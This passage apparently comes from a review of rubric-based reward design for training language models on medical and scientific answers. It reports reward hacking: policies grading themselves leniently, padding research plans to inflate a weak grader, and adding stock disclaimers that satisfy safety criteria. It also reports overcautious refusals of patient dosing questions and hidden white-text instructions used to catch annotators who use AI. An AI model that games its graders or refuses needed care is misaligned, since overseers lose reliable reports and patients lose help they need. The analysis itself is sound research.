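| Trained with a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as judge | 44.6% |
| Trained with itself as judge | 48.6% and 50.0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 46.2% |

The two self-graded results come from different sampling settings for the judge. Self-grading also removed the need for a second set of 32 processors and shortened each training step by 25 to 35%.

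A policy that grades itself could learn to grade leniently, but the researchers found no decline in its agreement with physicians' verdicts. The criteria probably help, because it is harder to justify crediting an answer for a dose it omits than to overrate its general quality. However, the model was already lenient before training, scoring its own answers at 28.8% when GPT-4.1 scored them at 14.7%.

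The comparison with GPT-5 is weak evidence of general medical ability, because the smaller model had trained on 4,000 conversations from the same benchmark. Completeness and awareness of context improved most, while communication quality fell as the responses grew longer, much like the loss of appropriateness in the medical experiment above. Ye, Yue and colleagues tested only on HealthBench, so their results can't show whether the model learned any medicine.

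### Learning from the rubric without a judge

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, remove grading from training altogether. Their method relies on the fact that a model answers much better, by the rubric's standard, when it can read the rubric first. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical questions rose from 33% to 78%. A training step works as follows:

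1. The policy writes one response without seeing the rubric.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the question, the rubric and the response. At each point in the response, it computes how probable every possible next token is.
3. The update moves the policy's probabilities closer to those of the frozen copy.

Suppose the policy has written "Human cells are unharmed because they have no". The copy, which is given the penicillin rubric, might assign "peptidoglycan" a probability of 0.9 where the policy assigns it 0.3. The update then raises the policy's probability for that word, whereas basic GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage. False criteria remain a problem, because the copy would also follow a rubric with a criterion about immulcifiers.

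The researchers compared this method with GRPO on four models, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge for GRPO and GPT-5.4 for all evaluations. The table gives the average improvement in percentage points. The training questions came from RubricHub, which is also one of the three tests. The other two tests come from other sources.

| Test | GRPO with a judge | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medicine | +7.1 | +8.8 |
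| HealthBench | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| RubricHub, science | +2.9 | +3.5 |
| ResearchQA, science | +6.1 | +6.3 |

The two methods perform about equally overall, as Rezaei and colleagues conclude. Self-distillation's small lead in medicine comes entirely from the test that resembles its training data, and GRPO did better on HealthBench. The practical advantage of self-distillation is that it needed no calls to the judge model and wrote only one response per question, whereas GRPO wrote 16 and needed about a million judge calls for medicine and 1.6 million for science. With a stronger judge, GRPO sometimes did better. All four tests use rubrics, so a policy could score well on them by covering more points without reasoning any better.

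### Gains on tests without rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most direct evidence on whether the gains carry over to other tests. The paper tests its policies on GPQA-Diamond and on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. It also tries a form of self-distillation with the rubric in view, and imitation of responses that scored best out of six on a rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with four and eight billion parameters.

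| Training | MedQA, 4B | MedQA, 8B | GPQA-Diamond, 4B | GPQA-Diamond, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 69.0 | 41.1 | 42.9 |
| Explicit aggregation | 62.6 | 68.9 | 44.7 | 49.8 |
| ProRubric | 65.1 | 69.9 | 43.9 | 50.0 |
| Self-distillation | 60.8 | 67.7 | 36.4 | 40.2 |
| Imitation of the best responses | 59.5 | 67.8 | 36.0 | 31.0 |

In medicine, neither rubric reward produced a clear gain. Explicit aggregation lowered the smaller model's MedQA score in all three runs but raised its HealthBench score by almost six points. Zhu and colleagues' consensus rubrics, described in the previous section, showed the same pattern.

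The results are better in science, where both rubric rewards raised the larger model's GPQA-Diamond score by about seven points. This agrees with the smaller gains that Gunjal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report. One reason may be that scientific criteria often require a derivation or a specific fact, so a policy can't meet them just by naming a topic. Another is that these policies trained on science questions that Gunjal and colleagues had chosen to match the subjects in GPQA-Diamond. The smaller model's gain is uncertain, because its three runs with explicit aggregation scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4, and the last is below the untrained model's score.

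Self-distillation lowered all four scores. This may not be a fair test of Rezaei and colleagues' method, because the rerun limited training responses to 2,048 tokens and did not reproduce their gains on HealthBench and ResearchQA. Imitation raised the larger model's HealthBench score by nine points, more than either rubric reward did, but lowered its GPQA-Diamond score by twelve, a drop that is harder to attribute to an unfair test.

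## Can rubrics reward sound methods in experiments and analyses?

GPQA-Diamond and MedQA, the two tests without rubrics in the previous section, measure whether a policy picks the right option, not whether it can design an experiment. Running an experiment is the most direct way to test its design, but this is usually too slow and expensive for training. Reward designers therefore have a judge model read the plan, so the reward can only reflect qualities visible in the written plan.

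### What a reader of the plan can check

Roughly, an experiment is sound if its result would have been different if the hypothesis were false. The table breaks this criterion into parts for a plan to test whether a new compound slows a bacterium's growth. The laboratory dissolves the compound in a solvent and measures growth by how cloudy each culture becomes.

| Requirement | What a reader can check | What only the experiment reveals |
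|---|---|---|
| A test that separates rival hypotheses | The plan also counts living cells, because cloudiness alone cannot distinguish killing the bacteria from stopping their growth | Whether the counts differ clearly at the chosen doses |
| Controls | Some cultures get the solvent without the compound | Whether the solvent itself slows growth |
| Confounders | The plan corrects for the compound's colour, which could make a culture look cloudier | Problems nobody expected, such as a compound that sticks to the plastic |
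| Adequate samples | The plan justifies 17 cultures per group | How much the cultures vary |
| A fitting analysis | The analysis allows for similarities between cultures on the same plate | How similar they are |
| Feasibility | A supplier sells the compound | Whether it dissolves at the planned dose |

With 17 cultures per group, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. A reader can check this calculation. If the cultures' standard deviation is twice what the plan assumes, the same difference is only half a standard deviation, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 64 cultures per group.

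A policy can also write most of the middle column without understanding it. A criterion such as "includes a control" would credit a plan that compares treated cultures with untreated ones, even though any difference could come from the solvent. The judge model can reject that plan only if the criterion names the right control or the model already knows it.

### Goals and criteria from published papers

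In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans but did not carry the plans out. They took the questions and criteria from published papers. For each paper, Llama-4-Maverick described up to three new ideas and turned each into a set containing a research goal, 15 criteria and a reference solution. The goal describes the problem as it stood before the paper's researchers solved it. Claude-4-Sonnet then cut the 15 criteria to ten and chose the best set for each paper.

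The researchers built three collections this way: 6,872 training goals from machine-learning conferences, 6,573 from arXiv preprints in eight subjects such as physics and economics, and a third set from medical papers. They trained a separate copy of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each.

The grader was a frozen copy of the same model. It had an easier task than the policy because it could see the criteria and the reference solution. It first listed the plan's weaknesses, because it was too lenient without this step. Then, for each criterion, it found the relevant part of the plan and named any of seven general guidelines that this part violated. The guidelines require a plan to cover the whole criterion, give specific details, have no overlooked flaws, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problems and stay consistent with itself. A criterion counts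 as met only if the grader names no violation, which resembles the conjunctive grouping in the previous section. If a plan had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the seven checks, it would meet a criterion only about 48% of the time.

The reward is

reward = (criteria met / 10) − penalty,

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise. A plan of 760 words that meets nine criteria earns −0.1, less than a short plan that meets none. The researchers added the limit because plans grew much longer in early runs. The limit applies only to the plan itself, so the policy could reason at greater length first.

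One goal in the test set is to design a system that automatically improves the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Five of its ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The others include learning by trial and error, exploring diverse uses of each tool, and deciding when to stop by comparing successive versions of the documentation, which look like features of the published system. None of the ten requires a comparison with the original documentation, which is the obvious control. The guideline on overlooked flaws might lead the grader to notice that a plan lacks this comparison, but that guideline applies only to the part of the plan that addresses a criterion.

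### What the experts preferred

To find out whether training had improved the plans, the researchers asked 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the initial and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts read each pair, with 45 minutes allotted to each reading, for a total of 225 hours. After catching an annotator using a language model in a pilot, the researchers hid instructions in white text in the guidelines. These told any model given the document to insert an odd phrase, which would reveal its use.

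| Basis of comparison | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Expected results if someone followed the plan exactly | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

These percentages are shares of individual comparisons, although the paper's abstract describes the 70% as a share of goals. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

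The low feasibility score may have the same cause as the high soundness score. The guidelines define soundness as a more thorough investigation, with checks for confounders and competing hypotheses, and feasibility as fewer unnecessary steps. A policy that fits more experiments into 750 words will tend to score higher on soundness and lower on feasibility. It will also have less room to describe each one, which would explain the loss of clarity.

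All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the initial model's for two, and they were not unanimous on the other 67. If the experts had voted independently, each with a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, all three would have preferred it for about 34 goals and the initial model's for about three. The actual result is so close to this that the experts seem to have agreed little about which particular plans were better, although ties in the scores could conceal some agreement. The study is good evidence that experts prefer the trained model's plans on average, but much weaker evidence that any one plan is better than its rival, which is the kind of comparison GRPO relies on.

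### What each part of the reward contributed

The researchers tested the parts of the reward on a smaller policy with four billion parameters. Claude-4-Sonnet graded the results with the full set of criteria and guidelines.

| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitation of the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Full reward | 29.7% |
| Without the ten specific criteria | 20.9% |
| Without the seven guidelines | 19.8% |
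| Without choosing the best sample per paper | 28.8% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the initial model | 23.3% |

The full reward has an advantage here because it matches the test, so the researchers also had judge models compare plans without the rubric. The judges still preferred plans from the model trained with the full reward, choosing them over plans from the guidelines-only model in 63.4% of comparisons and over plans from the model trained on specific criteria alone in 69.1%. But on feasibility they preferred them in only 16.2% and 28.6% of comparisons, so adding the specific criteria to the guidelines seems to have made the plans much more complicated. Some of the difference could also come from longer training, since the full version ran for 200 steps and the other two for 100.

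The reference solutions met only 24.1% of the criteria, less than the trained model's plans. They summarise completed, published studies, so their low score can hardly mean that the designs were bad. Goel and colleagues attribute it to Llama-4-Maverick, which wrote vague summaries that left out important details. If so, a poor write-up of a workable study scores below a detailed plan that nobody has tried. Results for other models also suggest that detail matters a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B, which initially wrote very vague plans, improved from 4.9% to 18.5%.

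With the 30-billion-parameter policy, the self-graded score rose throughout training, but the score from the stronger Claude-4-Sonnet stopped rising after about step 120. On cost and effort, the frozen copy's scores improved while Claude-4-Sonnet's declined. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the weaker grader's scores. The criteria did not prevent this mild reward hacking, even though the policy never had access to them. The researchers used the model from step 100 for the human study. They could choose that point only because they had a stronger grader, and a company training the strongest available model would need human experts instead.

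### How well the judges agree about soundness

Claude-4-Sonnet was a questionable judge, since its overall preference matched the majority of experts in exactly half of the human study's comparisons. The table shows how well it and two other judge models agreed with the experts, measured by kappa, where 0 again means chance agreement.

| Judge model | Overall | Soundness | Expected results | Feasibility |
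|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

The majority vote of the three reached a kappa of 0.297 overall. Kappa is more informative than raw percentage agreement here. Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the experts on soundness 77.3% of the time, but mostly because both usually chose the trained model. A judge that always chose the trained model would have agreed with them about as often.

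The judges agreed most on the simplest part of the rubric, whether a plan covered everything in a criterion, where kappa between pairs of judges was about 0.6. Kappa ranged from 0.2 to 0.35 for overlooked flaws and for the justification of choices, and was at most 0.25 for cost and effort. Controls, confounders and feasibility fall mainly under these guidelines with low agreement.

Only judge models graded the medical and arXiv plans. The paper reports relative gains from training of 12 to 22% in its abstract but 10 to 15% in its results. Readers can check these figures against the three judges' separate scores.

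| Field | Criteria met before | Criteria met after | Relative gain | Trained model preferred without the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% | 23% | 64.7% |
| Medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% | 14% | 52.8% |
| arXiv | 27.3% | 30.6% | 12% | 50.0% |

The abstract's range is therefore about right, and the lower range doesn't fit the machine-learning result. In absolute terms, the plans met three to six more criteria out of a hundred.

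The last column averages the same judges' preferences when they compared two plans directly. In these comparisons, the gain almost disappears outside machine learning. The judges disagreed sharply. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro favoured the trained models, while Claude-4-Sonnet preferred the trained medical model's plans in only 28.5% of comparisons. Yet when Claude-4-Sonnet graded plans against criteria, it credited the trained medical model's plans with meeting more of them than the initial model's, 43.5% against 38.8%. No expert has settled which verdict is right for medicine. The model trained on medical papers improved by 17% on arXiv goals, against 12% for the model trained on arXiv papers, which suggests that much of what these policies learned was a general way of writing plans.

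### Criteria from a single paper

The machine-learning experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, which leaves 16% that were unnecessary. A good plan without those features loses reward, so training encourages a policy that cannot see the criteria to include any feature that some rubric might contain. This may be another cause of the complicated plans. In the documentation example, a system that learned from records of past tool use would fail the criterion on trial and error, even if it worked better. A single reference reaction in retrosynthesis causes the same problem, but there it affects the whole answer rather than one criterion at a time.

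Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, try to avoid this by writing criteria that any reasonable plan should meet. Their test uses 200 prominent papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. The abstract supplies an idea, and a model turns the paper's plan into yes-or-no questions about the introduction, literature, methods, experiments and resources. One paper measures how much a language model's answers deteriorate when a user tricks it into answering questions it has learned to refuse. Among the questions are:

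- Does the plan define a measure of how useful the answers are after the trick?
- Does it analyse how the loss depends on the difficulty of the task?
- Does it cite a certain paper, or similar work, on tricks that repeatedly rewrite the request?

Any sound plan for this idea needs the first item. The second is useful, but a smaller study could leave it out. Whether the third is needed depends on which tricks the study uses. A plan by GPT-5 met the first item but not the other two.

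Eight experts each checked the questions for one paper, rating whether they covered the essential parts of a plan. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5 for questions on methods and 4.5 for those on experiments. But a rubric can cover the essential parts of a plan and still reject other good designs. A more direct test would be to take two good studies of the same problem and grade each with the rubric drawn from the other.

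Graders agree far more on these questions than on which of two plans is sounder, presumably because the questions mostly concern whether something is in the plan. Two people who graded 30 plans gave the same answer 88.4% of the time (kappa 0.77). The judge model that Huang and colleagues chose, o4-mini, matched the final human verdicts 89.6% of the time, though all the judge models they tried were somewhat lenient. One drawback is that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored higher when they could write longer plans. Imitation failed here too. After training on 2,000 pairs of ideas and plans, two models scored lower and invented more material, especially in the literature sections.

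A stricter design compares the plan with the experiments in the source paper. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, introduce SCOPE, a test based on 300 machine-learning papers. A model reads about a new method and must plan how to evaluate it. GPT-5.2 then scores six parts of the plan from 0 to 5:

- the main experiments
- ablations, which remove one component of the method at a time
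- further analyses
- datasets
- baselines, meaning the older methods used for comparison
- metrics

The seven models averaged 14.8 points out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with 18.6, and scored 4.6 for further analyses but only 2.0 for datasets. No model averaged 3 or more for datasets, baselines or metrics. Liu, Wu and colleagues conclude that most models cannot yet design good experiments unaided, and that the main bottleneck is choosing resources rather than planning. But the low scores for resources could reflect poor choices, a narrow reference or both. Several datasets may suit the same experiment, so a good plan is most likely to differ from the paper in its choice of resources. In *Idea2Plan*, models likewise scored lowest on literature, where they have many acceptable choices, and the pattern recurred with papers from the journal *Nature Mental Health*.

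One rule in SCOPE doesn't depend on matching the paper's choices. If a plan invents a dataset or uses a metric that cannot measure the outcome, the judge gives that part zero. The rule is meant to stop averages from hiding fatal flaws, but the other five parts still count. A zero for datasets would take about 2 points off Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score of 18.6, even though an experiment cannot be run on data that do not exist. As a training reward, the rule would work better if it cancelled the whole score. Access to a search engine did not reliably prevent such errors. With it, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of zeros for fatal flaws rose from 7.7% to 14.0%.

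### Comparing judged designs with their results

All of this evidence comes from reading plans. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) runs a model's experiments in a simulator, so it can compare a judge's opinion of a design with the result.

The model has to find out how a catalyst turns one substance into another. Each of 200 simulated reactions follows one of 20 candidate mechanisms. In each of five rounds, the model chooses the initial amounts of starting material, product and catalyst. The simulator returns noisy measurements at six time points, and a program reports how well each mechanism fits all the data so far. The model succeeds if the true mechanism fits best at the end.

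In this closed setting, a program can measure how well an experiment separates rival hypotheses. The expected gain in information is

gain = H − Σ pᵢHᵢ,

where H is the present uncertainty about the mechanism, pᵢ is the probability of mechanism i, and Hᵢ is the uncertainty that would remain if i were the true one. Suppose four mechanisms are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. An experiment for which all four predict the same curve gains nothing. One that separates them into two pairs gains 1 bit, and one that separates all four gains 2. The researchers built a program that approximates this calculation and always chooses the experiment with the largest gain. It identified more mechanisms than any language model they tested.

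Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also graded the language models' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on four steps. Nearly all the models correctly identified which mechanisms still fitted the data. They differed more on experiment design (whether the proposed conditions directly test the difference between the remaining mechanisms) and prediction (whether the model states what each mechanism would produce).

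In one example, the catalyst first had to change into an active form. The better response proposed running the reaction with limited substrate, because one candidate mechanism needs an additional substrate molecule and should stall, while the others should not. The weaker response identified the same candidate mechanisms and aimed to test whether activation was reversible. But it proposed adding product, which doesn't test reversibility directly, and made only the vague prediction that the product might have an effect.

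Across ten models, accuracy in the simulated experiments had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the design score and 0.74 with the prediction score, where 1 would mean the same order. These results are the best evidence here that a judge model can recognise good experimental design. However, the correlations could also arise because stronger models both write better explanations and choose better experiments, even if the judge can't tell which of a model's experiments are good. GRPO needs reliable verdicts on individual responses, and the next table gives rank correlations at that level.

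| Scores compared | Experiment design | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent experts with each other | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Each expert with the judge models | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.59 and 0.72 |
| One of the researchers with the judge models | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| The two judge models with each other | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The judge models agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other on prediction. They do noticeably worse on design, which matters more for choosing an experiment. The samples are small (60 responses for the experts and 30 for the researcher), and the true value behind the researcher's figure of 0.43 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.75.

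The coarse scale would also make training harder, because a strong policy would often get full marks for every response in a group, and a group with equal scores gives GRPO no training signal. Among 48 responses written by models other than the judges, both judges gave 21 full marks for design, and the experts nearly always agreed. Neither expert check could show whether the judges recognise a really bad design, because none of the 48 got zero from both judges.

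Kuroki and colleagues also tested whether changing what the models wrote would improve their experiments. They gave nine models a new prompt that spelled out the four steps. Prediction scores rose for all nine, while design scores changed less and in both directions. Accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they show that a response can earn a higher score for its predictions with no measurable improvement in what the experiments reveal. The judges couldn't detect this because they saw the reasoning but not how informative the experiment turned out to be.

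Results from prompting may not carry over to training, and a policy trained on design scores might learn to choose better experiments. But training would also push the policy much harder than a prompt does to write text that judges credit. Where a simulator exists, information gain would be a safer reward, but computing it requires a complete list of hypotheses and a way to simulate each one, which few open scientific questions provide.

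### Analyses that a program can run

An analysis of existing data is easier to test than a laboratory experiment because a program can run it. The numeric check on the pollution problem described earlier failed models that named the right dispersion coefficients but used different ones in their calculations. A rubric that gave credit for naming the right coefficients would have rewarded some of these incorrect answers.

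Running the code doesn't reveal every unsound method, however. Suppose a biologist treats three mice, leaves three untreated and measures 100 cells from each. An analysis that treats the 300 cells in each group as independent runs without error, and anyone who repeats it gets the same result. But cells from the same mouse resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.1, each group contains only as much information as

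300 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 28

independent cells. With no real effect of the treatment, this analysis would still report a significant one about 55% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

A judge model could catch the mistake by reading the methods, if a criterion required the analysis to account for which mouse each cell came from. A program could catch it without such a criterion by running the policy's code on many simulated datasets in which the treatment has no effect and counting the false positives. But this would work only if whoever wrote the simulation thought to make cells from the same mouse more alike than cells from different mice.

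## Penalties for harmful medical and laboratory advice

A patient or laboratory worker may act on dangerous advice before anyone can correct it, so many rubrics include penalty criteria for harmful answers. The effect of these penalties on the policy depends on the reward formula and on whether the judge model can detect the harm.

### Four ways to encode a penalty

Suppose a rubric on treating an adult with anaphylaxis offers 37 points. A response earns 10 for recommending adrenaline injected into the thigh muscle at once, 10 for calling an ambulance, 7 for laying the patient flat, 7 for a second injection if the first doesn't help, and 3 for observation in hospital. A penalty criterion worth 9 points covers any dose several times the usual 0.5 mg. (These are the weights of Gunjal and colleagues multiplied by ten.)

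Designers can encode the penalty in four ways:

- Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give credit when the response meets them.
- HealthBench subtracts points. Each of its criteria is worth between −10 and 10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains.
- Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, phrase the item negatively but give credit when the response doesn't trigger it.
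- *CARE* (2026) uses a veto, which multiplies the whole reward by zero after any violation. Its vetoes target reward hacking, but the same formula works for harm.

In the table, M is the number of positive points a response earns out of P, and H is the number of penalty points it triggers out of N. The short response meets only the two 10-point criteria.

| Encoding | Reward | Complete, right dose | Complete, ten times the dose | Short, right dose |
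|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive phrasing | (M + N − H) / (P + N) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Subtraction | (M − H) / P | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Credit for an untriggered item | (M + N − H) / (P + N) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Veto | M / P, or 0 if H > 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.54 |

Every encoding except the veto ranks the complete response with a tenfold overdose above the short, safe one. The penalty for the overdose is 9 points, so meeting one extra 10-point criterion offsets it. The penalty would have to exceed 17 points to reverse this ranking, but HealthBench limits each criterion to 10.

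Positive phrasing and credit for an untriggered item use the same formula. Subtraction gives different rewards, but with the same weights it leads to the same GRPO update, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards for a question, and GRPO cancels both changes. If the three responses in the table form a group, their advantages, in table order, are +1.25, −0.05 and −1.20 under all three encodings, and +1.19, −1.26 and +0.07 under the veto.

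The phrasing of a criterion can still affect the judge model's verdicts. A judge that tends to mark criteria as met may pass a response that recommends an overdose if the criterion is "avoids an overdose", and may penalise a safe response if the criterion is "recommends an overdose".

### Clipping and vetoes

When penalty points are subtracted, a response that loses more points than it earns has a negative score. Descriptions of HealthBench differ on whether that score stays negative. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* and *OPD Before RL* (2026) allow negative scores for single conversations, while *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises them to zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also clips its training reward at zero.

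Clipping negative scores to zero removes differences between the worst responses. Suppose four responses score −0.8, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Without clipping, their advantages are −1.63, 0, +0.70 and +0.93. With clipping, the first two both get −0.96, so the update no longer discourages the most dangerous response more than the mildly harmful one. If all four scores are below zero, clipping makes them equal and the group has no effect on the update. Adding another dangerous claim to a response that already scores below zero also leaves its clipped score unchanged.

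A veto has a similar drawback. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, gives a reward of zero if the model fails any safety-critical criterion, and otherwise the share of criteria it meets. Models often met 10 of 11 criteria but scored zero because the one they missed was safety-critical. If a policy avoids the critical mistake only 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight attempts will receive only zeros.

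*HealthCraft* also groups its criteria into weighted categories, with a weight of 0.20 for safety, but the reward does not use these weights. If the reward were a weighted sum, a model that failed every safety criterion could still score 0.80.

*Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a model to question patients, checks for a safety failure before adding up scores. A reply that fails receives a fixed maximum penalty instead of zero, so the reward can distinguish dangerous replies from merely useless ones.

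Vetoes also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a rubric has five safety criteria and the judge wrongly flags each one 3% of the time, about 14% of safe responses will score zero. These false alarms are probably more common in responses that discuss risky treatments, which would encourage the policy to avoid the subject.

### False statements and omissions

A negative weight can penalize an omission rather than a dangerous statement. *OPD Before RL* reproduces a HealthBench conversation in which a user with neck pain from leaning over a phone asks how to improve their posture. A response earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and 6 for advice to text less and call more. It loses 5 points for failing to recommend professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse or numbness develops.

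On these three criteria alone, an empty response scores −5/15, or −0.33, and a response with both pieces of advice but no warning scores 0.67. This penalty has the same effect under GRPO as a 5-point reward for including the warning, by the same algebra as before.

Zhu and colleagues score false statements lower than omissions. Their judge model marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward includes the average of these scores. With yes-or-no verdicts, a response with the wrong dose and one with no dose would both get zero for a criterion on the dose. The rubric writer also doesn't have to predict the mistake, because any false claim about a criterion's subject scores −1. Correct criteria can still offset a wrong one, however. A response with two correct criteria and one wrong averages 1/3, the same as a response with one correct and two missing.

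### What training with penalties achieved

*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe responses to 5 to 13% of 222 patient questions. If such responses occurred at random, between 34% and 67% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one. In the other groups, no response would be penalized for unsafe advice, so the penalty would not affect the update.

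Zhu and colleagues compared their three verdicts with yes-or-no verdicts on the same consensus rubrics. Using three verdicts raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4 and the average on the five medical tests with fixed answers from 52.6 to 54.5. The untrained model had averaged 53.9 on those five tests, so training slightly lowered that average with yes-or-no verdicts and slightly raised it with three.

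The training reward was about 0.75 with three verdicts and almost 0.80 with yes-or-no verdicts. The researchers suggest that yes-or-no verdicts had rewarded longer answers with unsupported claims. The result is encouraging, but each figure comes from one training run, and none of these scores counts harmful statements.

Other experiments found less benefit from penalties. Gunjal and colleagues saw no change in the HealthBench score when they removed the Pitfall criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reweighted the rubric and also turned criteria about needless tests into penalties of −1, but the new rubric did not restore appropriateness. These penalties made up only 2.6% of all criteria, so the experiment was a weak test of penalties.

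The same paper uses failure clauses, each of which cancels the credit for a group of criteria. Before training, a needless high-risk test lowered the reward with these clauses by 5.8 points out of 100, but did not lower the reward under explicit aggregation. The effect after training was small. Policies trained with the clauses scored 36.8 for appropriateness, with a standard deviation of 2.7 between runs, compared with 34.5 for policies trained after the researchers had removed most of the clauses.

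### The cost in refusals and hedging

A penalty for false statements can make silence the better choice. Suppose a correct statement earns a points, a wrong one loses b, and leaving it out changes nothing. Stating it raises the average reward only if the probability that it is right exceeds

b / (a + b).

With Zhu and colleagues' scores, this threshold is 50%. With a credit of 5 and a penalty of 9, it is 64%. A veto can raise it much further. If the rest of a response is worth 0.8 and stating the dose would add 0.1, the policy has to be right about the dose at least 89% of the time for stating it to be worthwhile. Training favours whatever gets more reward on average, even though the policy doesn't calculate this threshold.

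This caution may be desirable for a drug dose, but it is dangerous when the patient needs an answer. One remedy is to penalise the omission too. In the second example, a 5-point penalty for leaving out the statement lowers the threshold from 64% to 29%.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured both kinds of harm. They started from 100 cases in which primary-care physicians had asked specialists for advice. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1, clearly harmful, to 9, clearly needed. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower counts as harm by commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher counts as harm by omission.

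The models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model the researchers evaluated. A policy that always refused would therefore rank worst on overall harm, even though it would never make a harmful statement.

The share of omissions is probably somewhat overstated, because the grader often counted an action as missing when the response only implied it. Many of the missing actions involved counselling and follow-up, which a physician asking a narrow question might not expect.

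The main score in this benchmark would be a better starting point for a reward than penalties for false statements alone. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the advice is appropriate) and recall (how much of the needed advice is present), with more weight on severe errors. A response with perfect precision but a recall of 0.2 scores 0.33, compared with 0.8 for a response whose precision and recall are both 0.8.

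Gringras (2026) argues in *IatroBench* that models learn to refuse when reward functions punish harmful statements heavily and omissions lightly. In one of the benchmark's 60 scenarios, a patient who has taken a sedative for years will run out before a new psychiatrist is available, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose in all five attempts, although it warned about sudden withdrawal and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about a similar patient, it gave a schedule every time.

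Refusal may be partly defensible here, because the benchmark's reference answer describes the short schedule as an incomplete emergency measure. Across models, however, critical actions that conflict with safety training appeared 13.1 percentage points less often in responses to patients than in responses to doctors, while other critical actions showed no significant difference. The two versions of each scenario also differed in wording and clinical details, so the gap doesn't come only from who was asking.

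These results don't show that training penalties caused the refusals. Gringras chose scenarios where safety training was likely to conflict with good care, and did not train any models. Across the five models compared, the gap between patients and doctors barely correlated with the amount of safety training (0.10), though five models are too few for a useful test.

Adding an omission penalty doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply it. A detailed evaluation by Claude Opus 4.6 found harmful omissions in 551 responses, but the benchmark's main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found none in 477 of them. Gringras attributes this disagreement largely to a scoring rule that limits a refusal's harm score if the refusal directs the user to help they can use. A more capable judge would have to follow the same rule.

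### Warnings are easier to detect than false claims

A policy could avoid the neck-pain penalty by including one sentence about seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse, and it could add nearly the same sentence to every medical response. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that standard disclaimers can satisfy criteria that require safety information. The judge only has to find the sentence, so a response can meet such a criterion even if the rest of its advice is unsafe.

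The judge can detect a tenfold overdose only if it has learned the usual dose or the criterion states it. If it detects the error in only 30% of cases, a 9-point penalty lowers the policy's reward by an average of 2.7 points. Writing the limit into the criterion solves this problem, but only for errors that the rubric writer anticipated.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) measured how often rubrics miss errors of this kind. In 12,147 cases, scoring with the rubric and comparing without it ranked different answers higher. The largest category, 33% of these cases, involved false or unsafe content that no criterion covered, though the rubric's choice was defensible in some of the others. In one example, a response to a medical coding task listed the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. It still met all four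 criteria because the rubric required only that the code appear somewhere.

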